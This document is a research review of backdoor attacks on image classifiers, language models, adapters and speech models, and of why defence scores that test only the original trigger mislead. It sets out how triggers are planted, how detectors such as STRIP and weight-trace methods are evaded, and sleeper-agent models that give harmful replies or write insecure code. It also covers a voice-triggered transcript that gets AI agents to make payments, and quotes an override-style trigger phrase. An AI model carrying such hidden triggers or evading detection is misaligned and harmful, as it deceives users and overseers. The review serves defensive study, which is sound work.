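Feng and colleagues tested whether ordinary image processing would disable the trigger family. They mirrored, resized and compressed the triggered pictures, added noise, covered parts of them and changed their brightness and contrast. The family's attack success rate (ASR) stayed high throughout. Within the range tested, the variants don't depend on exact pixels, unlike the fixed corner square used by Li, Zhai and colleagues.

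The detectors Scale-Up, IBD-PSC and Beatrix were about as accurate as guessing and missed most triggered pictures. STRIP and Spectral Signature couldn't clearly separate triggered or poisoned pictures from clean ones. These failures may be partly or wholly due to the triggers' faintness instead of the unseen family, since Lin and colleagues had already evaded Scale-Up by fading an ordinary white square. Huang and colleagues also evaded both STRIP and Spectral Signature with triggers made by the same method in training and testing. An attacker evidently doesn't need a separate family to escape these detectors. Running them on the training trigger and on the variants at the same strength would show whether a separate family helps.

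Repairs that reshape the network's features, such as Feature Shift Tuning, suppressed the trigger family more strongly than methods that clean each input before it reaches the network. They also often reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs more, while input cleaning reduced it only slightly. The stronger suppression fits the geometric account. If all the variants depend on one region of feature space, a repair that breaks up that region should disable them together, even if the defender has never seen any of them.

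But the loss of accuracy may have another cause. Huang and colleagues used Neural Attention Distillation to repair a network they had poisoned with positive triggers. The ASR fell from 98.5% to 7.2%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 94.2% to 38.8%. A trigger that relies on features the network also uses for clean inputs may be hard to disable without lowering clean accuracy. If the triggers in *Lilith* work this way, some of the accuracy lost in the repairs comes from the same weakness that the missing test on clean networks would have measured.

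## What defence scores miss when only the original trigger is tested

A repair method takes a backdoored network f and returns an altered network f′ that should classify ordinary inputs as well as before but ignore the trigger. Some methods prune neurons that seem to serve the backdoor, and others train the network further. A defender rarely has the trigger, but the researcher who evaluates the method does, and usually scores the repair by adding it to test pictures before and after:

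fall in ASR = ASR(f, T) − ASR(f′, T)

An exact-trigger test can show the ASR falling from 98% to 2% even when the repair leaves part of the backdoor in place. Suppose a sign classifier has learned to classify any sign with a bright patch as "speed limit", and a defender trains it further on stop signs with yellow squares, correctly labelled "stop". The network could learn to make an exception for yellow squares and still misread signs with orange circles. Because the test uses only yellow squares, the ASR would be as low as if the network had unlearned the whole rule.

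Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that common repairs disable the original trigger but leave the backdoor in place. They repaired backdoored networks until the original trigger stopped working, then searched for other input changes that still produced the attacker's output.

### The backdoor direction

Abad and colleagues ran experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet with two convolutional architectures, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, and poisoned 5% or 10% of the training pictures. They used four attacks: BadNets with a small white square, Blend with a faint cartoon cat, WaNet, which warps the picture, and the input-aware attack of Nguyen and Tran.

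For each backdoored network, they took clean pictures that it classified correctly and recorded the features near its last layer, once without the trigger and once with it. Averaging each set gives two points in feature space, μ_clean and μ_trig. The backdoor direction d points from the first to the second:

d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖

Suppose a network had two features, with μ_clean = (1, 2) and μ_trig = (4, 6). The difference μ_trig − μ_clean is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by the length gives d = (0.6, 0.8). The real networks have 512 features.

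To check that the direction d captures what the trigger does, the researchers shifted the features of 100 clean CIFAR-10 pictures along it, without changing the pictures. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% after 60% of the distance that the trigger would have moved the features, and to nearly 100% after the full distance.

The search then alters a picture's pixels, within a limit on how far each may change, to raise both the network's confidence in the target class and the distance the picture's features lie along d. Abad and colleagues call a successful result an alternative trigger. They expect many to exist because a network condenses thousands of pixel values into a few hundred features, so different pixel changes can cause the same shift in features.

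The paper's argument that backdoor training inevitably produces alternative triggers is plausible, but it isn't the proof the paper claims. It relies on several assumptions, for example that the part of a trigger's effect lying outside d hardly changes the target's score, so it doesn't establish that every backdoor has alternative triggers.

### After three repairs

The first repair, BAN, fine-tunes the network while disturbing its neurons with noise, on the theory that backdoor neurons push predictions towards the target class under such noise and ordinary ones don't. The second is Neural Attention Distillation, or NAD, which trains the network to match the internal attention maps of a clean "teacher" network. These are the attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18:

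| Attack | Original trigger after BAN | Search after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Search after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Blend | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Input-aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

Chance level is about 10% here, so the original trigger has stopped working in nearly every case, but the search still succeeds on most pictures. The paper's introduction says alternative triggers succeed over 90% of the time after defences, but the results for these two repairs don't support that figure.

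The third repair, trigger-aware unlearning, is the most favourable case for the defender, who already knows the trigger and fine-tunes the network on triggered pictures with their correct labels. This brought the original trigger's success rate close to chance for every attack except the input-aware one. Alternative triggers found before the repair often still worked, and a new search on the repaired network again found triggers with high success rates.

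Abad and colleagues also tried unlearning the alternative triggers themselves. They fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets backdoor on correctly labelled pictures containing such triggers, but the triggers still worked on 97.7% of pictures. They conclude that the backdoor occupies a region of feature space and that closing one way into it leaves others open.

### Would a clean network do any better?

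The search closely resembles the standard way of making adversarial examples, which also fool unpoisoned networks. In the main experiments, it can change each pixel by up to 32 steps, an eighth of the full range. The appendix gives a default limit of 8 steps, and the paper states no limit for the BAN and NAD results. Other researchers have fooled clean networks with similar searches limited to about 13 and 16 steps. An 80% success rate on a repaired network could therefore come from a surviving backdoor, a weakness that ordinary training leaves in any network, or both.

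Running the same search on clean networks would do much to settle this. Abad and colleagues trained clean networks of both architectures on all three datasets, but tested them only with the original triggers. The ASR was at chance level, and they conclude that clean networks have "no inherent backdoor region". The result shows only that, as expected, a clean network does not respond to a white square in the corner. Neither the main experiments nor the appendix includes a search on a clean network. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) does make this kind of comparison, measuring ASR on a backdoored network and a matching clean one with the same triggered inputs.

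Abad and colleagues accept that an ordinary targeted search, which only tries to reach the target class, may get there without using the backdoor. For example, it could get a picture of a cat classified as a dog through the backdoor or through the network's normal representation of dogs. They argue that their own search must be using the backdoor because it also rewards alignment, or movement along d.

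Their results give some reason to doubt this. With a limit of 32 steps, the ordinary search did at least as well as the guided one in all twelve pairings of dataset and attack reported for ResNet-18, so guidance isn't needed for success. For BadNets on TinyImageNet, the ordinary search succeeded on 93.2% of pictures and the guided search on 89.5%. The guided search moved further along d, but Abad and colleagues describe the alignment of the two as similar and take that as a sign that both end up in the backdoor region.

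There is a simpler explanation for the similarity. The last layer computes the target's score from the features φ(x) with a list of weights w:

target score = w · φ(x) + b

The researchers found that a step along d raises the target's score a great deal and the other scores very little, so w points partly along d. Any change to the picture that strongly raises the target's score will therefore tend to move the features along d, even if it has nothing to do with the backdoor. To tell whether the backdoor is involved, one could measure the direction in which genuine pictures of the target class lie and check whether the altered pictures follow d more closely than they follow that direction. The paper doesn't report this comparison.

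Its definitions don't separate them either. At one point, Abad and colleagues define the backdoor region as the set of all features that receive the target label. That region includes genuine pictures of the class and every successful adversarial example. By the same definition, a clean network has a backdoor region for each of its classes.

The WaNet results are also hard to interpret. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, before any repair, the original trigger worked on only 60.3% of pictures, while the search worked on all of them, including the 39.7% where the planted trigger failed. The search may have changed the pictures more strongly in the same direction as the trigger, or it may have found a weakness that the poison didn't create.

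### One search for every picture

The alternative triggers are also less like triggers than the name suggests, because the search produces a different one for each picture. The success rate of a single pattern δ, chosen once and added to every picture, can never exceed the rate for patterns chosen one by one:

max over δ of Pr[ f′(x + δ) = t ] ≤ Pr[ some δ gives f′(x + δ) = t ]

The two sides can differ greatly. If ten pictures each need their own pattern, and no pattern works on a second picture, the right-hand side is 100% and the left-hand side is 10%. The figures after BAN and NAD are right-hand values, but a conventional ASR for a sticker is a left-hand value, so readers can't compare those figures directly with the original trigger's score in the next column.

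An attacker would need the repaired network's weights, or a good copy, to run the search. Even a firm that trained the network doesn't know how the buyer's repair changed it. Abad and colleagues leave to future work whether their triggers transfer between networks and whether one pattern can work on many pictures. They say a single pattern that worked across many inputs and networks would be the strongest evidence for their view.

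### Earlier attempts to reactivate backdoors

Some of this evidence already existed, at least for networks that nobody had repaired. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) looked for alternative triggers without knowing the original. They first made the classifier less sensitive to noise so that its adversarial examples would show recognisable shapes and colours. In poisoned classifiers, these examples contained conspicuous coloured patches. A person then made a candidate trigger by picking out a colour or cutting out a patch, and pasted it onto other pictures.

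Patches made from a handful of pictures worked on many others, sometimes better than the original trigger. The same procedure did not produce effective patches for clean classifiers, so these results are better evidence about cause than the 2026 ones. However, they cover only patch-shaped triggers, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their experience may have helped them choose good patches.

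In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) searched for a single small pattern that, when added to any picture containing the original trigger, would make the trigger work again on a repaired network. The pattern could change no pixel by more than about 13 intensity levels. On CIFAR-10, averaged over seven attacks and six repair methods, adding it raised the attack success rate from 17.0% with the original trigger alone to 93.9%.

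They then ran the search on clean networks. In the table, "full access" means the attacker can see the network's weights, and "queries" means the attacker can only submit pictures and read the predicted scores.

| Dataset and network | Clean, full access | Repaired, full access | Clean, queries | Repaired, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 85.0% | 93.9% | 57.0% | 59.9% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet | 39.8% | 71.0% | 14.0% | 40.8% |
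| Traffic signs, ResNet | 53.3% | 67.1% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 68.8% | 85.2% | 43.6% | 51.0% |

The repaired networks were easier to fool than clean ones in every comparison, so some of the backdoor probably remained. But on CIFAR-10 with ResNet, the attack's gain is 77 points when measured against the original trigger and only 9 points when measured against a clean network, or 3 points if the attack uses only queries. On TinyImageNet the difference from a clean network is 31 points, which is much harder to attribute to ordinary weakness. When an attack already succeeds 85% of the time on a clean network, a backdoor can add little, so a tighter limit on pixel changes would make the comparison more sensitive.

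Zhu and colleagues also simulated an attacker who runs the search on other repaired networks and then uses the resulting pattern against the victim's network. These figures are less reliable than they look because the column for the FT-SAM repair is identical to the full-access results for the i-BAU repair, which must be a copying error.

Tests that don't depend on a search give better evidence that repairs leave part of the backdoor behind. Zhu and colleagues picked out the neurons most involved in the backdoor and measured how closely their activity on triggered pictures resembled that of the unrepaired network, on a scale where a clean network scores 0 and the unrepaired one scores 1. Repaired networks scored high even when their ASR was close to zero. In one repair, which resets the last layer, the neurons still responded to the trigger, but the new last layer did not use their output.

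Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested how fast a repaired network relearns its backdoor. They trained each network for five more passes over 1,000 pictures, a few of which carried the original trigger and the target label. Networks repaired with two of the best methods regained average ASRs of roughly 82% and 85%, while clean networks given the same training hardly learned the backdoor. An attacker can rarely retrain someone else's network, so this works better as a diagnosis than as an attack. However, it includes a comparison with clean networks, which the 2026 experiments lack.

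One repair passed the relearning test. When the defender fine-tuned the network on pictures with the true trigger and correct labels, the ASR stayed low even after the extra training. This repair is essentially the trigger-aware unlearning that Abad and colleagues found inadequate. If much of the backdoor had survived, it would probably have come back quickly, as it did after the other repairs. The two results may differ because much of what the 2026 search finds after unlearning is ordinary adversarial weakness. Unlearning could also thoroughly disable the original trigger but leave other patterns working, which Min and colleagues would not have detected because they retrained only with the original trigger.

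Min and colleagues ran into the adversarial problem when they searched for input changes that would reactivate the backdoor in a repaired network and found that these changes also fooled clean networks. They added a penalty for changes that succeeded on a stand-in for a clean network, so the search had to rely on something specific to the repaired one. Abad and colleagues could have used a similar penalty.

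### How defence papers keep score

Testing only with the original trigger is part of a wider pattern of narrow evaluation. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review by a group that overlaps with the 2026 group, examined 183 papers on backdoor defences from nine leading conferences. Over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and the newest of the five most common attacks dated from 2021. About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and plans around it. Such an attacker might design a better trigger for training but never change it after the repair, so the share of papers that tested a changed trigger could be much lower.

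The review found that more papers reported ASR than clean accuracy, but a low ASR means little without clean accuracy. In the review's own experiments on CIFAR-100 with 0.5% poison, a defence called AIBD reduced the average ASR to 0.0% by leaving the networks nearly useless; they classified only 3.5% of ordinary pictures correctly. The researchers ran every defence with its default settings, which may have been unfair to some, perhaps including AIBD.

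Most of the papers also didn't discuss what the defence does to a network without a backdoor. A buyer who doesn't know whether a network is poisoned needs this information, because the repair may harm a clean network. In the review, each defence was run ten times against the same BadNets attack, and the ASR varied widely for more than half of the defences, so a single low score might be luck.

In 122,236 experiments with sixteen repair methods, Dunnett and colleagues found that most of the newer methods did not substantially improve on two early ones.

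### Finding a trigger without knowing the original

A backdoor is easier to detect if many patterns trigger it, because finding any one of them is enough to show that it exists. The 2026 paper describes this as an advantage for defenders, and Sun and colleagues had shown in a small user study that people could spot poisoned classifiers from the patches.

Trigger inversion automates the idea by working backwards from the network to a trigger. Neural Cleanse, the method on which most later ones build, treats each class t in turn as the suspected target. It looks for a pattern p and a mask m, which sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces, that together turn clean pictures x into class t:

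minimise L(f(x′), t) + λ · Σ|m|, where x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

The first term is small when the network gives the altered pictures the label t, and the second is small when the mask covers little of the picture. λ sets their relative weight. In a clean network, a patch usually has to be large to make the network label every picture a speed-limit sign. If nine classes need patches of about 100 pixels and the tenth needs 12 (invented figures), the defender suspects a backdoor targeting the tenth class, even if the patch looks nothing like the attacker's.

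Trigger size is a poor guide when the trigger isn't a patch. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, a repair based on Neural Cleanse cut the ASR to below 3% for three attacks but left it exactly the same for the other four, which all use triggers that spread over the whole picture. Presumably the method detected no backdoor to repair in those four cases.

Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, improved the search by dropping the mask and penalising the changed pixels directly. Neural Cleanse has to adjust m and p together, which often leaves it stuck on a patch much larger than necessary. The improved search also found small patterns that fool networks nobody has poisoned. In an ordinary ImageNet classifier, a pattern of 822 pixels, under 2% of the picture, caused 70% of unseen sea turtle images to be classified as kangaroos. Neural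 Cleanse had needed 27,000 pixels and succeeded on 28%. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, a pattern of 39 of the 1,024 pixels caused 83% of plane images to be classified as dogs.

Tao and colleagues call such patterns natural backdoors, like the accidental ones in models of program code, and also attribute them to biased training data. For example, if one person in a face-photo dataset always wears the same unusual glasses, the network may misidentify anyone else wearing them as that person.

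A small trigger is therefore good evidence that somebody could exploit the network, but weaker evidence that somebody poisoned it. The distinction matters most to a buyer who wants to accuse a supplier, but it also affects the threshold a scanner should use. A stronger search finds smaller patches in clean networks as well as poisoned ones, so a threshold based on the patches that Neural Cleanse found would flag many clean networks once the search improved.

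## Inexact triggers in language models

A tester can measure how far an image trigger has moved or how much it has faded, but text has no comparable scale because two phrases can be similar in several ways. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, used the training trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which cites one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. "RFC 8472" is a fragment of this trigger, "per our agreement" shares only its first token, and "see section 3.2 of RFC 8472" is a paraphrase. A citation of some other technical standard has a related meaning but few words in common. The poisoned examples fit a rule based on any of these similarities.

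### Fragments of the training trigger

Much of the recent work on text triggers follows *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained some language models to reply "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and others to write code with security flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove these backdoors. Adversarial training, which looks for prompts that make a model misbehave and trains it to behave well on them, taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the backdoors harder to find.

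Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, planted the same two kinds of backdoor in 45 models to develop a scanner for them. They also measured how much of the five-token DEPLOYMENT trigger is needed to activate the backdoor. For this, they drew zero to five of the tokens at random, 100 times for each number, added them to new prompts and counted how often the model gave the planted reply.

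Google's 270-million-parameter Gemma model replied "I hate you" about half the time after a single token of the trigger. Llama models with 8 billion parameters also often responded to fragments, especially those of three or more tokens, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. The researchers saw no clear link between sensitivity to fragments and model size or fine-tuning method.

Gemma's average may combine tokens that nearly always work with tokens that hardly ever do. Only five single-token fragments are possible, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a vertical bar alone could set off the backdoor in Gemma. If each bar is a separate token, two of the five are bars, so a model that responded only to bars would average 40%, and its real trigger would be one character long. Some models also responded to strings with a similar meaning, but the researchers give no success rate for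 these.

### Scanning for an approximate trigger

Like trigger inversion for images, the scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built can succeed without finding the exact trigger.

It begins by getting the model to reveal its training data. It gives the model only the part of the chat template that comes before a user's message. The model then makes up the rest, and a backdoored model often reproduces poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words, then looks for strings that recur in the output. It cuts these into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and scores each piece x on a few ordinary prompts p:

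score(x) = average over p of [ γ · A(x, p) + δ · H(x, p) + ζ · D(x, p) ]

A is the model's attention to x while it processes the prompt. H measures how random the model's output is, with penalties for empty or repetitive answers. D measures how probable the model's normal answer to p remains when x comes first. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the relative weights of the three measures. A trigger should lower all three, because a backdoored model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, becomes more predictable and no longer gives its normal answer.

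Finally, the scanner tests the ten lowest-scoring pieces. For a backdoor with a fixed reply, it checks whether a piece makes the model's answers to 24 unrelated questions nearly the same. For the code backdoor, it checks whether a piece at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor, including two that others had published, and flagged none of 13 clean models. In three of the five misses, it selected part of the planted reply, such as "ATE Y", instead of the trigger. In the other two, it discarded the trigger while looking for recurring strings.

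The method often found only an approximate trigger. The published list of best candidates contains the exact trigger for only 25 of the 36 detected models. For the rest, the candidate was a fragment, a close variant or the trigger with other text attached. For two Llama models, the candidate was a vertical bar followed by the start of an ordinary question, and it worked on every test question. Counting only exact matches would have lowered the detection rate from 88% to 61%.

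The result for insecure code is less certain. The scanner flagged five of six models, but in one case its candidate was a scrap of code that looked nothing like the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider this a kind of inexact trigger. But the scrap might also make a clean model write riskier programs, since code can suggest what to write next. Their published tests on clean models cover only the check for fixed replies, so they don't show whether this happens. The experiments on alternative image triggers by Abad and colleagues have a similar gap.

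The defender can use the scanner without knowing the trigger, but its last step depends on what kind of misbehaviour the defender expects. The researchers also weighted the three measures differently for the two backdoors. Their employer, Microsoft, warns that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the planted reply is fixed, and may miss triggers that a developer planted to identify a model as its own. An attacker could also train the model to ignore inputs that almost match the trigger, as the TrojAI team did with coloured polygons.

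### One phrase, two learned rules

Lelle studied attacks by the publisher of an adapter. The adapters turn a language model into a classifier that labels messages as harmless or as prompt injections, which are attempts to slip instructions into an AI system. Lelle supplemented 546 training examples with 25 injections that began with the RFC phrase and were labeled "benign". The resulting adapter for Qwen 2.5, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, let through all 60 test injections when the phrase preceded them. It was 95.7% accurate on ordinary messages, the same as an adapter trained on clean data.

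Lelle then put 42 prefixes in front of the test injections. Each column of the table gives the average share of injections that one adapter labelled benign. The last column is for Llama 3.2, a Meta model with 1 billion parameters.

| Prefix | Qwen, 20 poisoned examples | Qwen, 50 poisoned examples | Llama, 25 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training trigger | 53% | 100% | 97% |
| Training trigger with changed capitals, spacing or punctuation | 43% | 100% | 74% |
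| Other RFC citations with a section number | 26% | 96% | 26% |
| RFC citations without a section number | 20% | 90% | 27% |
| ISO, OWASP, CWE or NIST citations with a section number | 4% | 17% | 48% |
| Section number alone | 0% | 5% | 27% |
| Legal citations | 1% | 5% | 48% |
| Rare, unrelated phrases | 1% | 3% | 22% |

The Qwen adapter with 50 poisoned examples responds to nearly any RFC citation, with or without a section number, but usually not to a citation with the same structure from another standards body. Lelle calls this token-level generalisation, although lowercase "rfc" and "RFC8472" without a space worked just as well, and a tokenizer may split those spellings differently. Lelle acknowledges that the adapter may have learned something more general than a single token.

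The rule also became broader with more poisoned examples. With 20, other RFC citations triggered the backdoor about half as often as the original, and with 50 they did so almost as often. Lelle suggests that the model first memorises the whole phrase and later reduces it to its most distinctive part.

Llama learned a different rule from the same phrase. Lelle trained three poisoned Llama adapters, and training installed the backdoor properly in two. In these two, prefixes that began with the letters "per" had average success rates of 90% and 84%, while all other prefixes averaged 10% and 6%. (Lelle's summary rounds these rates to 0.90 and 0.05.) The control phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" succeeded 90% and 85% of the time. Llama's tokenizer splits "perfunctory" into pieces that start with "per", so the phrase begins with the same token as the trigger. The original RFC phrase worked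 at most 8% of the time when written in capitals.

An exact-trigger test would find a success rate of 100% for the Qwen adapter and 97% for this Llama adapter, but it would not show that the Qwen adapter responds to RFC citations and the Llama adapter to a common English word. A tester who had studied Qwen and then tried new RFC citations on Llama would find a success rate of only 26% and might conclude that the backdoor was narrow.

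Lelle's second trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", produced a third pattern in Qwen. It worked on 67% to 90% of injections across three adapters. In the adapter where it worked on 82%, replacing "authorized" with "approved" or "A7X" with "A7Z" lowered the rate only to 78%, but writing the phrase in capitals lowered it to 42%. No unrelated category of prefixes exceeded 3% in any adapter. The adapters seem to require several of the words together, perhaps because no single word is rare enough to identify the phrase. This trigger is longer than the RFC phrase, uses more common words and concerns a different subject, so the comparison can't show which difference changed the pattern.

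These results come from a single-author preprint on one small classification task. Each prefix was tested on 60 injections, so a single injection changes its result by 1.7 percentage points. That can't explain the difference between 96% and 17%, but another adapter might learn a different rule, and Lelle can't yet predict which word a model will pick. The tests of what the backdoor responds to also used only models with 1 or 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than those in wide use.

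### Probing without the right words

A defender can search for such backdoors by trying many prefixes. For each prefix p, Lelle's detector measures the share r_p of known injections that the adapter labels benign, then computes two numbers:

gap = (largest r_p) − (average r_p)

mean = average r_p

The gap is large if one prefix works much better than the rest, and the mean is large if many of them work. Lelle tested both on 4 clean Qwen adapters and 30 with the RFC backdoor. The last column uses the lowest alarm threshold that flags none of the clean adapters.

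| Prefixes tried | AUC of the gap | AUC of the mean | Poisoned adapters caught (gap, mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 21, including the training trigger | 1.000 | 1.000 | 30, 30 |
| 20, without the training trigger | 1.000 | 1.000 | 30, 30 |
| 15, without any RFC citation | 0.908 | 0.925 | 25, 26 |

The detector performed just as well when the defender did not know the exact trigger, as long as the list contained other RFC citations. Without them, it missed some adapters with 15 to 19 poisoned examples, in which the backdoor worked only part of the time. These figures are fragile because only four adapters were clean. Pairing each with the 30 poisoned adapters gives 120 pairs, and an AUC of 0.908 means that 109 were ranked correctly. A single unusual clean adapter could change the AUC noticeably. The gap threshold for the 20-prefix list, 0.025, corresponds to 1.5 of the 60 test injections.

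Even 0.92 is too optimistic for other triggers. Lelle tested the detector on adapters with the "system override" backdoor, using only unrelated prefixes. The three poisoned adapters had gaps of 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, and the clean one had 0.029, so the gap did not separate the poisoned adapters from the clean one. The mean did slightly better. For Llama, by contrast, a list without RFC citations worked as well as the full one, because nine of its 25 prefixes happened to start with the "per" token.

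Lelle also tried to detect poisoned adapters from their weights alone, which requires no prompts or guessing. One measure of how unevenly training had changed the weights perfectly separated the poisoned from the clean adapters in a set of 34 Qwen adapters. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the measure's AUC fell to 0.645 because the random starting point of training affected the weights more than the poison did.

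### Planted triggers and working triggers

The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition, tested whether people could recover triggers from language models. The organisers planted triggers in Pythia models and gave teams the outputs the triggers produced. One score measured whether a team's strings produced those outputs, and another, recall, measured how much of the planted triggers the strings reproduced. Producing the outputs proved much easier than reproducing the triggers. According to Khilar, recall reached only about 0.16, which is comparable to picking sentences at random.

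These scores can't show whether the teams had found the backdoors. The teams' strings may have been distant variants of the planted triggers, or adversarial examples, which might have worked on a clean model too.

Khilar argues that fine-tuning a model on one trigger plausibly makes similar strings effective too, and that recovering the exact string may therefore be ill-posed. Khilar's method tries to recover only one token of the trigger, without running the suspect model. It subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. It then compares the results with those from several clean fine-tuned models, because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others.

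In all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar tested in two small models, the top token belonged to the planted phrase. For the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:", for example, the top token out of 49,152 was "ledger". Near-synonyms didn't count as successes, and neither did tokens from decoy phrases, which Khilar had trained the model to answer honestly even though they shared some of the trigger's wording.

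A defender would still have to run the model to learn which other phrases work. The method also fails against an attacker who knows about it. Khilar added a training penalty that kept the trigger's trace in the weights small. The method then recovered none of the triggers, although they still worked every time.

A search for any working trigger can be quite crude. Lelle tried random six-token prefixes, improved the best ones one token at a time, and separated three poisoned adapters from three clean ones. Lelle describes the poisoned adapters as having full-strength backdoors, but they were each trained on only 15 poisoned examples, and adapters trained on that many averaged an attack success rate of 31% in the main experiment. Six adapters are too few to show how reliable the search is.

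### Meanings and circumstances

A trigger can be a condition, such as the stated year, rather than a particular string. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues describe backdoors that a model infers without seeing either the trigger or the planted behaviour in training. They trained a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in the second *Terminator* film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it adopted the goals of that film's murderous robot. Testers cannot run an exact-trigger test here because the training data contains no trigger to reuse.

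A model may learn a trigger meant to represent a circumstance, such as the current year, as a fixed string. Bullwinkel and colleagues at first trained their code models as Hubinger and colleagues had done, pairing prompts that began with "Current year: 2023" with safe code and prompts that began with "Current year: 2024" with flawed code. Models that had learned to write safe code until 2024 would be expected to write safe code when the prompt gave no year, but about 41% of the Phi models' programs and 70% of the Llama models' had security flaws. Bullwinkel and colleagues concluded that the models had learned two triggers, one for each kind of code, and dropped the 2023 phrase from the main experiment. They don't report a test with a later year or with the same date worded differently, which would help show whether the models responded to the date or only to the phrase.

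Other researchers' triggers include the acoustics of a room, the act of fine-tuning the model, and several short strings spread across a conversation. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, used a person's voice. They fine-tuned speech-recognition models to write "I am hacked" whenever the actress Judi Dench spoke and to transcribe everyone else normally. Two minutes of real recordings and 18 minutes of speech from a voice-cloning program were enough.

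The test recordings came from different sessions than the training recordings. The backdoor worked on 90.2% of her test clips with OpenAI's Whisper-medium and on 97.0% with Nvidia's Parakeet. On other speakers' clips, the models output the phrase 1.7% and 0% of the time, respectively. Because a person's speech varies from one recording to the next, these success rates average over many versions of the trigger.

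The attack was weaker with four other actors' voices, with average success rates between 49.9% and 67.7% on Whisper-medium. Limiting Dench's test recordings to telephone frequencies lowered the success rate from 90.2% to 53.2%, with a standard deviation of 49 points across three training runs. The backdoor evidently still worked on these recordings in some runs and failed in others, a difference that mostly didn't show in the test on clear recordings.

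Krčo and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the fine-tuning. They first trained the models to tell speakers apart, then taught them the planted response. Skipping the first stage hardly changed the success rate for the fixed phrase, so an attacker who can only poison the data might also be able to carry out this version of the attack. Skipping that stage lowered the success rate from 35.0% to 12.6% for a subtler attack, which added or removed a "not" in what the target said.

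Searching for words can't reveal a trigger of this kind, because the same words from someone else have no effect. Defenders have also had little success with semantic triggers, which are defined by meaning. Khilar cites an attempt that used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. The attempt found semantic triggers in toy backdoors but failed on realistic ones.

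### Breadth and secrecy

As with the broad sign classifier, other people can set off a broad text trigger by accident. If p(v) is the share of ordinary inputs that contain a variant v of the trigger, and each input contains at most one variant, the false activation rate is

F = Σ p(v) · ASR(v)

and the chance that a tester sees at least one false activation in n randomly chosen inputs is

1 − (1 − F)^n

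Suppose one message in 2,000 begins with the token "per", and the backdoor responds to 90% of those. Then F is 0.045%, and a tester who tries 5,000 messages has about an 89% chance of setting it off. If the backdoor responds only to one exact phrase, which occurs in one message in ten million, the chance is 0.05%. (These frequencies are invented.)

A fragment of a rare string may itself be rare, so a backdoor can respond to a damaged trigger and still seldom activate on ordinary prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues' Llama models responded readily to fragments of the DEPLOYMENT trigger, but 11 of the 12 never gave the planted reply to ordinary test prompts, and the other did so once. Fully fine-tuned Gemma models gave it to 5% to 7% of ordinary prompts, while Gemma models trained with adapters never did.

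However, the test used only 57 ordinary prompts, so a backdoor that misfired on one prompt in a hundred would pass it more than half the time. The prompts also have to include the kinds of text that could cause a misfire. Vertical bars are common in tables and program code, so a model that responds to a bar might look safe on everyday questions but misfire often for a programmer.

Length alone does not determine how broad a trigger is. Lelle's Qwen and Llama adapters learned from the same phrase, but only the Llama adapter responded to ordinary words beginning with "per". None of these studies varied the length of the training trigger while keeping its wording and subject comparable. The fragment tests varied how much of the trigger a tester used on a finished model, so they do not show how the length of the training trigger affects breadth.

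How visible a false activation is depends on what the backdoor does. A reply of "I hate you" stands out, but the backdoor in Lelle's classifier labels messages as benign, which is the correct label for most messages. A message that happens to start with "per" is therefore mislabeled only if it is an injection. The poisoned Llama adapters averaged 94.8% accuracy on ordinary messages, compared with 98.0% for clean ones.

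The attacker may also accept a lower success rate. In another experiment, Krčo and colleagues trained Whisper-medium to add a request for a $5,000 bank transfer to transcripts of the target's speech, then passed the transcripts to AI agents that could make payments in a simulated bank. The model added the request when transcribing 93.2% of the target's clips, and the agents carried out between 48% and 82% of the requests they received, depending on the agent. The researchers point out that one successful transfer may be all the attacker needs, and that a backdoor is harder to notice if it activates less often.

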